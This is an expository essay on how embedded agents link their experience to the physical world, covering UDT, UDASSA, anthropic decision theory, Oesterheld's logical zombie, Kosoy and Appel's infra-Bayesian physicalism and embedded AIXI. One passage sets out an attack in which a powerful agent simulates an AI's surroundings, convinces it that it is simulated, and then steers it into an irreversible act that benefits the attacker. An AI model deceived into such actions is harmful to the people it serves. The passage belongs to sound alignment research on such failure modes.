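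When the agents aren't identical, Armstrong has them look for a self-confirming linking, a belief about how their decisions relate that comes true if they all hold it. Two agents who both believe "we will decide alike" reason in parallel and do decide alike. They would also reason in parallel if both believed "we will decide differently", which would make that belief false. If each copy has a 50% chance of valuing a winning ticket at 0.05 more than its face value, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming when the ticket's price is below 2/3 or above 2/3 + 0.05, but not in between. The theory doesn't cover how agents should divide the gains when they want different things.

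### UDASSA, an earlier theory with a bridge

Before UDT, Dai had tried to answer the question of location with probabilities, in a theory called UDASSA (for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption"). Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains it in terms of observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Under UDASSA, you treat your present observer-moment as a random choice from all of them, weighted by Solomonoff's method. If the shortest program that outputs a description of the observer-moment *o* has K(*o*) bits, its weight is roughly 2^(−K(*o*)).

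Finney expected most of the weight of observers like us to come from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that selects an observer within it:

$$m(o)\approx 2^{-(\ell(\text{universe})+\ell(\text{selector}))}$$

The selector is a bridging rule, because it specifies which part of the physical world constitutes a given experience, and its length affects the probability. If locating one observer takes ten more bits than locating another in the same universe, the first has about a thousandth of the second's weight. This penalty has a clear benefit in an infinite universe, where an observer can't be chosen uniformly at random. Most locations take a long time to describe, so the total weight stays finite.

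In the Sleeping Beauty problem, if all three possible awakenings have descriptions of the same length, tails has probability 2/3. If the Tuesday awakening takes one more bit to specify, the weights are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 and tails has probability 3/5. The answer therefore depends on the programming language. Carlsmith doubts that the shortest programs divide neatly into a universe and a selector, and asks why, on this theory, you aren't a quark, which is much easier to specify than a person. Finney considers only objects about as complex as ourselves, but that adds another rule about what counts as an observer.

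Dai gave up the theory in two emails in September 2007 and later reposted them as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In the main example, a mad scientist has scanned your brain and imprisoned you in a simulation. He rolls a fair ten-sided die, and if it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. He then asks whether the die landed on 0 and will support your family if you answer correctly. All the copies give the same answer.

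Across the ten equally likely results there are 91 copies that should answer "yes" and 9 that should answer "no", so UDASSA gives 0 a probability of 0.91. Dai would answer "no", because that supports the family in nine results out of ten, and the number of prisoners makes no difference to the family. Dai concluded that one should decide by the weight of the outcomes that depend on the decision, not by the weight of one's own experience. The weights could then express how much one cares about each outcome, and there was no need to find the one correct programming language for measuring them.

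### Does this hide a question of fact?

A commenter under Dai's emails accepted the answer "no" but not the conclusion. The prisoner may be right to be 91% sure that the die landed on 0, but betting on it is still a mistake because the family gets paid once per result, not once per copy. On this view, the example shows only that someone can be rightly confident of an outcome and still be wrong to bet on it. Beauty, too, may want to know whether the coin landed tails even if she has no bet to make, and a theory that tells her which bets to take seems to leave her question unanswered.

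Armstrong replies that probability is the wrong tool here. In 1,000 experiments, about 500 awakenings follow heads and 1,000 follow tails, so tails is the result in two-thirds of awakenings but half of experiments. We can't use arguments for probability based on sure losses to choose between these figures until we specify how much the copies value each other's gains. Schwarz is more optimistic about self-locating beliefs. He and Meacham independently proposed a rule for updating them, and Schwarz showed that, under the usual idealised conditions, it is the only rule that maximises expected accuracy and the only one that avoids sure losses over time.

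But an agent that cares only about accuracy also has to decide how to count awakenings. Let *p* be Beauty's confidence in tails, and let her penalty be the squared distance between *p* and the truth, which is 1 for tails and 0 for heads. If she adds up her penalties over all awakenings, the expected total is

$$\tfrac12p^2+\tfrac12\cdot2(1-p)^2$$

which is lowest at *p* = 2/3. If she averages them within each experiment, the factor of 2 disappears and the lowest value is at *p* = 1/2. This is a strong reply on Armstrong's behalf. The coin did land one way or the other, and everyone agrees on how many awakenings follow each result, but even a purely intellectual interest in the coin gives no definite answer until one chooses between the total and the average. *Another attempt to explain UDT* goes a little further and says that Beauty can act as if there were no fact about which day it is.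 Strictly, the argument shows only that she doesn't need such a fact to make her choice.

The reply is less convincing when Dai extends it from copies to whole worlds. Dai's 2009 post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares several interpretations of the weights in a prior. The weights might measure how real each world is, but then it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real. Or all possible worlds might be real, and the weights might measure how much one cares about each. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, which builds partly on Dai's work, also argues that the usual definitions of probability fail and looks for a replacement.

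If weights are a form of caring, ordinary expectations become hard to explain. Dai accepted that a UDT agent could no longer assign a small probability to seeing a teacup turn into a pheasant, but said it could still be willing to bet a lot of money that this won't happen. A critic found this circular and asked why people would happen to prefer orderly worlds. Two physicists who disagree about whether teacups can become pheasants seem to disagree about the world, and it would be strange to tell them they merely have different tastes.

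An agent can use UDT without accepting this. Armstrong's calculations use an ordinary probability for the coin, and only the treatment of copies depends on the agent's values.

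## Do other theories avoid the bridge, or build a better one?

Armstrong's calculations assume that everyone knows who the copies are. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, argued that causal and evidential agents need this knowledge, and that nobody knows how to get it in general. Both kinds of agent update on what they observe, so they have to work out which possible worlds contain someone making that observation.

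Oesterheld's first example has five cellular automata, all equally likely at the start. Two contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that makes the given observation. That leaves two worlds, each with a probability of one half. In one, the only agent making the observation takes the first of two actions, and in the other it takes the second. An evidential agent therefore takes the action that is taken in the better world. The calculation is simple, but it assumes that someone can inspect a grid of cells and tell whether it contains an agent making a particular observation.

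### Two problems with buttons

In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same utility function sit in separate rooms, each with a button. The world gains 1 if agent 1 presses and loses 50 if agent 2 presses. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. Should you press?

If agent 2 also counts as you, a causal agent thinks it is equally likely to be either agent, so it values pressing at ½ × 1 + ½ × (−50) = −24.5 and refuses. If agent 2 is someone else, the causal agent can only be agent 1, so it values pressing at 1 and presses.

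An evidential agent refuses in both cases if the two agents tend to do the same thing. If they always match, pressing means that both press, for a total of −49, while refusing gives a total of 0. If they match with probability *r*, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 50*r* and refusing has an expected value of −50(1 − *r*), so the agent refuses whenever *r* is above 51%.

Oesterheld points out that this is essentially Newcomb's problem, with agent 2 as the predictor's simulation. A causal agent has a reason to take one box if it might be the simulation, but not if the predictor uses some other method. Armstrong had already argued that this difference in method shouldn't matter.

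In One Button Per World, the evidential agent's choice also depends on the bridge. The prior assigns equal probability to two possible worlds, each containing one agent with a button. Pressing gains 1 in world 1 and loses 50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. If the agent in world 2 is too, you might be in either world, and pressing is again worth −24.5. If it isn't, your existence rules out world 2, and pressing is worth 1.

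| Problem | Does the second agent count as you? | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | yes | refuses | refuses |
| One Button Per Agent | no | presses | refuses |
| One Button Per World | yes | refuses | refuses |
| One Button Per World | no | presses | presses |

An agent that keeps both worlds in play doesn't have to answer the question in the second column. It asks how the second agent's behaviour relates to its own. If they match with probability *r*, the advantage of pressing over refusing is

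$$\tfrac12\big(1-50r\big)-\tfrac12\big(-50(1-r)\big)=25.5-50r$$

With a perfect match, this value is −24.5. The agent presses only if *r* is below 51%, the same threshold the evidential agent used in the first problem. A slightly worse match changes the value only slightly, but deciding that the second agent isn't you changes it from −24.5 to 1.

### A bridge built from behaviour

One might decide who counts as you by looking at results, so that a physical process implements a program to the extent that its behavior correlates with the program's output. Oesterheld thought this idea promising but at first rejected it as a bridge. Merge sort, which splits a list and recombines the sorted parts, and insertion sort, which puts items into place one at a time, always give the same output. Yet they work so differently that their experiences, if they had any, would presumably differ too. The dependence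 between two uncertain quantities also can't be reduced to a single number, though requiring a perfect correlation would avoid this problem.

In October 2017 Oesterheld returned to the idea in a separate proposal, which Treutlein (2017) shared on the AI Alignment Forum in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*. As the title indicates, the proposal aims to build a bridge rather than do without one.

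The objection about sorting has little force for making decisions, because all that matters about the second agent in the button problems is whether it presses, however it decides. But a strict behavioural test, which demands perfect correlation, still excludes a second agent that matches you 99% of the time. An evidential agent in One Button Per World then rules out world 2 and presses, although by the prior pressing is 24 worse than refusing.

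Oesterheld suspected there is no objective fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. A critic replied that there would then be no fact about which agents exist, and so no objectively correct decision theory. Oesterheld accepted some relativism and compared decision theories to priors, axioms and ultimate goals, which people can't justify by anything deeper. The critic answered that a starting point can be right or wrong even if nobody can prove it.

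### Reasoning as a logical zombie

The alternative is to make sure the agent never has to ask whether a world contains it. For this, Oesterheld borrowed Benja Fallenstein's idea of a logical zombie, a person who could have existed but doesn't. There is a program that would compute the person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anyone ran it, but nobody ever does.

Fallenstein used the idea in a variant of counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy predictor tells you that a coin with a one-in-1,000 chance of heads has landed heads, and asks whether it should create a benevolent AI or destroy humanity. Had the coin landed tails, it would have created the AI if it expected you to choose destruction, and destroyed humanity if it expected you to choose the AI. Choosing destruction saves humanity in 999 cases out of 1,000. In those cases, the version of you that hears "heads" never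 physically exists, but its answer determines what happens.

Logical zombies that conclude they exist are wrong, but Fallenstein thought this error was harmless as long as their choices didn't affect the real world. In this case their choices do affect it, so Fallenstein recommended choosing destruction and being deeply sad about it, because anyone who really exists to feel anything is in the world that is about to end.

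Oesterheld's theory adds a logical zombie of the agent to every world model. The zombie has no physical connection to anything. The agent then reasons as if it were certainly the zombie, and conditions on its own choice in the evidential way. If *Z(o)* is what the zombie outputs on the observation *o*, the rule amounts to

$$\max_a \sum_w P\big(w\mid Z(o)=a\big)\,U(w)$$

Every world now contains the agent, so the observation rules none out. Oesterheld treats the zombie as a useful fiction and doesn't claim that zombies exist or that you might be one.

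The zombie's choice matters only because it correlates with what physical agents do. In One Button Per Agent, the zombie refuses to press because its refusal is evidence that both physical agents will refuse. A world full of rocks may have a high probability, but it doesn't affect the choice because nothing in it correlates with the zombie's output. In problems with copies or forgetful sleepers, the theory behaves like Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. A causal agent can't use the same approach, because a zombie causes nothing and the agent would be indifferent between all its actions. One would first have to redefine causation so that the zombie's output "logically causes" what the physical agents do.

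The drawback appears in One Button Per World, where the agent never presses the button, even if world 2 very obviously contains no instance of it, as long as the agent there tends to behave in the same way. It gives up a guaranteed gain for the sake of a world that its own existence has ruled out. Oesterheld found this counterintuitive and thought that the best justification for updatelessness is precommitment, which doesn't apply here because the agent couldn't have committed itself before it existed. Oesterheld also admitted that the theory could be seen as a very wrong bridge, one that matches the agent's algorithm to a fiction instead of to its real instances. An ordinary evidential agent with a generous bridge, which counts anything that could be you as you, might be more reasonable.

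Anyone who accepts that an agent should pay in a counterfactual mugging it was born into has already accepted most of this drawback. But if only earlier commitments justify paying, there is a good reason to reject the logical zombie.

### Dai's reply

Dai answered that UDT already dealt with naturalized induction in this way, that Oesterheld's theory looked more complicated, and that its advantages weren't clear. Oesterheld had known that UDT avoids bridges, and listed three differences:

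- Nobody has fully specified UDT, because it relies on an undefined mathematical intuition module. The zombie theory should be easy to specify, given a solution to naturalized induction.
- The zombie theory isn't updateless about logic. In the mugging that depends on a digit of pi, it would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit.
- It chooses an output for the present observation instead of a whole policy, so it shares UDT1.0's difficulty with two copies that have to give different answers.

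Only the first would favour the zombie theory, and it is smaller than it looks, because the rule needs the probability of each world given the zombie's output. Someone still has to determine how strongly a piece of matter correlates with an abstract program, which was the job of Dai's module. Oesterheld conceded that UDT should be just as easy to specify if it is simply the updateless and evidential member of this family, as Dai said.

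Their motives differed more than their theories. Oesterheld thought most people had abandoned evidential decision theory because of medical versions of Newcomb's problem, in which a harmless act is a symptom of an illness. He didn't find those cases convincing, and naturalized induction seemed to him a better reason to change the theory. The zombie theory does without a bridge in much the same way as UDT, and it leaves the same question about dependence unanswered.

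### Kosoy's two universes

Vanessa Kosoy had built something similar in 2014 while trying to measure the intelligence of agents that are part of the world. The first version, in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, gives the agent an innate model, a rough description of the universe that includes the machine the agent runs on. It also has a decoder, which reads the agent's program off a history of the universe, for instance by looking at what the machine has in memory at the first moment. Each hypothesis *H* has the weight

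$$2^{-L(H)}\big(1-e^{-t(H)/t}\big)$$

where *L(H)* is its length in bits, *t(H)* is the time for which it agrees with the innate model, and *t* is how long the designer expects that model to hold. If *t* is 100 steps, a hypothesis that breaks the innate model after one step has about a hundredth of the weight of an equally long one that never does.

A program's intelligence is the expected utility of the universe, supposing that the decoder finds this program in the machine. If the machine doesn't contain the program, the supposition is false, so the calculation searches for contradictions only to a depth too shallow to refute it. This works in simple cases, where the consequences of a choice have short proofs but the choice itself takes much longer to derive.

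This version assumes a bridge, since the innate model and the decoder together specify where in the universe the agent is. Kosoy called the framework "partially updated" for the same reason, and soon found it fragile. Suppose the innate model describes the agent as a human brain down to the particles, and the agent discovers that it is really a computer simulation accurate only down to molecules. It then has no reason left to trust its own thoughts. The agent also did badly in counterfactual muggings where it doesn't exist in the other world.

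Kosoy's replacement, the updateless intelligence metric, separates an ideal universe from the real one. The ideal universe contains the agent's machine working perfectly, safe from anvils. The real universe has no restrictions beyond Solomonoff's preference for short programs. The score of a program *q* is

$$I_U(q)=\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathbb{E}_L\big[U(Y_D)\mid Q(X_T)=q\big]\;\Big|\;N\Big]$$

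Here *X_T* is the ideal universe that program *T* generates, *N* is the condition that *X_T* contains the intact machine, and *Q* is the decoder. *Y_D* is the real universe that program *D* generates, and utility *U* depends only on *Y_D*. The inner average, over *L*, accounts for uncertainty about logic and gives more weight to conclusions with shorter proofs.

The two universes are linked only logically. If the ideal machine contains *q*, that is evidence about what imperfect copies of the machine do in the real universe. The ideal agent closely resembles Oesterheld's zombie, which came three years later. Kosoy still assumes a decoder, but only in the ideal universe, where it is correct by definition. In the real universe, Kosoy uses no bridge and relies on the logical probabilities to locate the agent.

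The new metric needs a utility function that applies to every possible universe. Kosoy's example is an agent that values certain patterns in the Game of Life. The designer chooses one way of reading any universe as a grid of cells, scores the cells that obey the rules of the game, and adds a separate score for those that break them. The choice of reading matters little, because a universe that contains the game in some other simple encoding is only slightly more complicated to describe. But this reading is a bridge for values that the designer has to supply.

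### The price of a point of view

Kosoy's later work with Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor, starts from the problems that bridging rules cause for an agent that learns. Kosoy explained the main problem to Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, using an AI whose pixels all go black because a towel covers its camera. An AI like AIXI, whose hypotheses describe its own observations, can easily form the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, after which the constants of nature change. "All pixels are black" is a very simple event in the camera's data, so the exception adds little to the length of the hypothesis. The hypothesis is absurd to a physicist, because the laws of nature would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe.

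Kosoy and Appel (2021) describe other problems in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An agent of this kind takes its own existence as given, so it can't treat the fact that evolution explains its existence as evidence for the theory of evolution. Before it has any data, it finds being a random clump of dust about as plausible as being a robot, because a rule linking its data to either one takes about as long to state.

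It is also open to attack. A powerful agent in some hypothetical universe could simulate the AI's surroundings and make the AI's data very easy to locate inside the simulation. Each bit this removes from the bridging rule doubles the weight of the hypothesis that the AI is being simulated. Once the AI is convinced, the attacker can make the simulation depart from reality at a chosen moment, leading the AI to do something irreversible that benefits the attacker.

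Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners make many more mistakes than Solomonoff's method does in learning a bridging rule. If the rule takes a thousand bits to state, Solomonoff's method will learn it after about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes, which isn't many, so one could argue that needing the rule is only a fixed disadvantage. But in a game where a practical learner has to guess a password of *n* digits, each additional digit multiplies the possible passwords by ten.

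### Which computations a universe is running

Their remedy is to state every hypothesis from a bird's-eye view, without mentioning the agent's observations. The agent then looks for places in the hypothetical universe where its own source code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. Orseau and Ring had earlier tried to place AIXI in space and time, but according to Kosoy, their solution had problems and they didn't take it much further.

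A physicalist hypothesis, in their sense, is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and works out which programs the universe is running. A simple case shows how. Suppose a certain program outputs 0 or 1, and the hypothesis gives these probabilities for a lamp:

| Lamp | If the program outputs 0 | If the program outputs 1 | Smaller of the two |
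|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| off | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 0.3. This overlap is the part of the lamp's behaviour that could be the same whatever the program outputs, and the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp always copied the output, the overlap would be 0, so the universe would certainly be running the program. If the lamp's behaviour didn't depend on the output at all, the overlap would be 1, and the program might not be running anywhere.

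In general, the transform assigns weights to triples (*y*, α, *x*). Here *y* lists the actual outputs of all the programs, *x* is the physical state, and α is the set of output lists that the physical facts leave open. A program is running if every list in α gives it the same output. The weights have to meet two conditions:

1. The actual list *y* is always in α.
2. Take any rule that replaces *y* with another list, and keep only the weight for which the new list is still in α. The original hypothesis must allow the resulting weights on outputs and physical states.

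The second condition means that we can change the mathematics in any way that makes no difference to the physics. In the lamp example, let *m* be the weight on "lamp on, output left open". If we change every output to 0, the hypothesis allows at most 0.2 for "lamp on", and if we change every output to 1, it allows at most 0.9. So *m* can't exceed 0.2, the figure in the last column.

### Why ordinary probabilities fail

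The test relies on Knightian uncertainty about the program's output, which means the agent doesn't know the odds. Infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case over a set of probability distributions. Under the lamp hypothesis, this set includes every probability from 0 to 1 for the program's output.

Suppose the agent instead gives each output a probability of exactly one half, and the lamp ignores the program. Intuitively the universe need not be running it. Let *m* be the total weight on "output left open", and let *a* and *b* be the weights on "running with output 0" and "running with output 1". If we change every output to 0, the weight on output 0 becomes *m* + *a*, which can't exceed one half, because the hypothesis fixes the odds. Likewise, *m* + *b* can't exceed one half. But all the weights have to add up to 1 if they are to account for the whole probability:

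$$m+a\le\tfrac12,\qquad m+b\le\tfrac12,\qquad m+a+b=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=0$$

The transform therefore treats the program as running, although the lamp has nothing to do with it. It does the same with every program, so it can no longer distinguish a universe that runs the agent's code from one that doesn't. In Kosoy's example, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2, because you already know that the result is 4. The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour to compare policies meaningfully. Kosoy finds this need for uncertainty unsurprising, since an agent that is part of the universe can't hold a full description of something larger than itself.

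It also raises a doubt about objectivity. Suppose one agent has worked out a program's output and another hasn't. To the first agent, every universe seems to contain the result, so whether a universe is running the program would depend on which agent is judging. Kosoy and Appel reply that the first agent is itself a physical object, so once it knows the result, the universe does contain it. They leave open whether two rational agents would always come to agree.

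### Real and fake memories

Kosoy and Appel disagree with UDT about which copies of itself an agent should take responsibility for. A UDT agent supposes that its code implements a policy on every input. Some of those inputs might reach only copies that someone has built with false memories, and an agent that takes responsibility for such copies can't trust its own memory. Learning depends on that trust, so no theorem could guarantee that the agent learns.

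Kosoy and Appel's agent takes responsibility for its action after a given history only if the universe also ran its code at every earlier stage of that history. For example, if someone builds a copy today with ten years of invented memories, the agent ignores the copy because its code never ran during those ten years. The agent also takes responsibility only if the computer it uses for calculations is working correctly. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative. The definition weakens the objection that a UDT agent with a bad prior might serve imaginary rewarders forever, but it loses some of UDT's simplicity.

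The theory handles values in a similar way. A rule that translates each physical state into a number of paperclips would be another bridging rule, with the same problems. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to the computations that a universe runs. An agent that wants diamonds starts from a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, and cares whether the universe runs the calculations in which diamonds appear.

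A closer look at a universe may always reveal more computations, so the transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. The theory therefore requires that an agent's losses never increase when the universe runs more computations. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy can never make things worse. If one copy suffers a loss of 0.2 and another a loss of 0.9, the total is 0.2, because only the best-off copy's loss counts. Most people, however, think some lives would be worse than none. Kosoy later called this requirement the strongest objection to the theory, but still regarded the theory as the best guess about naturalized induction.

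In 2025, *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism* presented new definitions that remove the requirement. Other gaps remain. Kosoy and Appel had not proved that such agents learn quickly, although quick learning was the main reason for getting rid of bridging rules. A later proposal gives up on guaranteeing that the agent learns about the physical universe, because some mistakes are irreversible. It requires only that the agent learn enough mathematics to plan well according to its prior.

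According to Kosoy and Appel, physicalist hypotheses require no bridge rules. They are right that the agent never has to guess how pixels correspond to particles, since the transform derives the agent's location and inputs from the rest of the hypothesis. But each hypothesis must already specify how the physical world would differ if programs gave different outputs. The lamp calculation, for example, began with such a table. The theory improves on UDT by turning Dai's unspecified judgments about dependence into something an agent can state, assign a probability to and revise, but it can't derive them from a list of physical states alone. The agent also still has a fixed set of possible observations and actions.

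### Universal induction from the inside

AIXI can't become a physicalist in this way because it is uncomputable and so has no source code to look for. Most recent work on embedded versions of AIXI changes other parts of the theory. The infra-Bayesian agent of 2026 assumes the bridge, since its designers specify what counts as an observation and where the policy enters the world.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* deals with AIXI's inability to consider a world that contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, and its own behaviour can't be approximated this way. A larger class of hypotheses would let agents of equal power reason about each other. But the larger class wouldn't by itself show an agent which machine in the world computes its actions, so this approach also assumes the bridge.

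Wyeth and Hutter come closer to the question with joint AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. They call this the most direct way to embed AIXI, and note that people had usually assumed, without analysing it in detail, that it would fail. Joint AIXI can use its actions as evidence, as an evidential agent does.

Joint AIXI's data are still a single string of actions and percepts, so a program that simulates a physical universe also needs a selector, as in UDASSA, to find that string. Joint AIXI therefore learns a bridging rule as part of each such hypothesis. Kosoy's towel also remains a problem for it, because a program that makes an exception for the moment when all the pixels go black is only slightly longer than one that doesn't.
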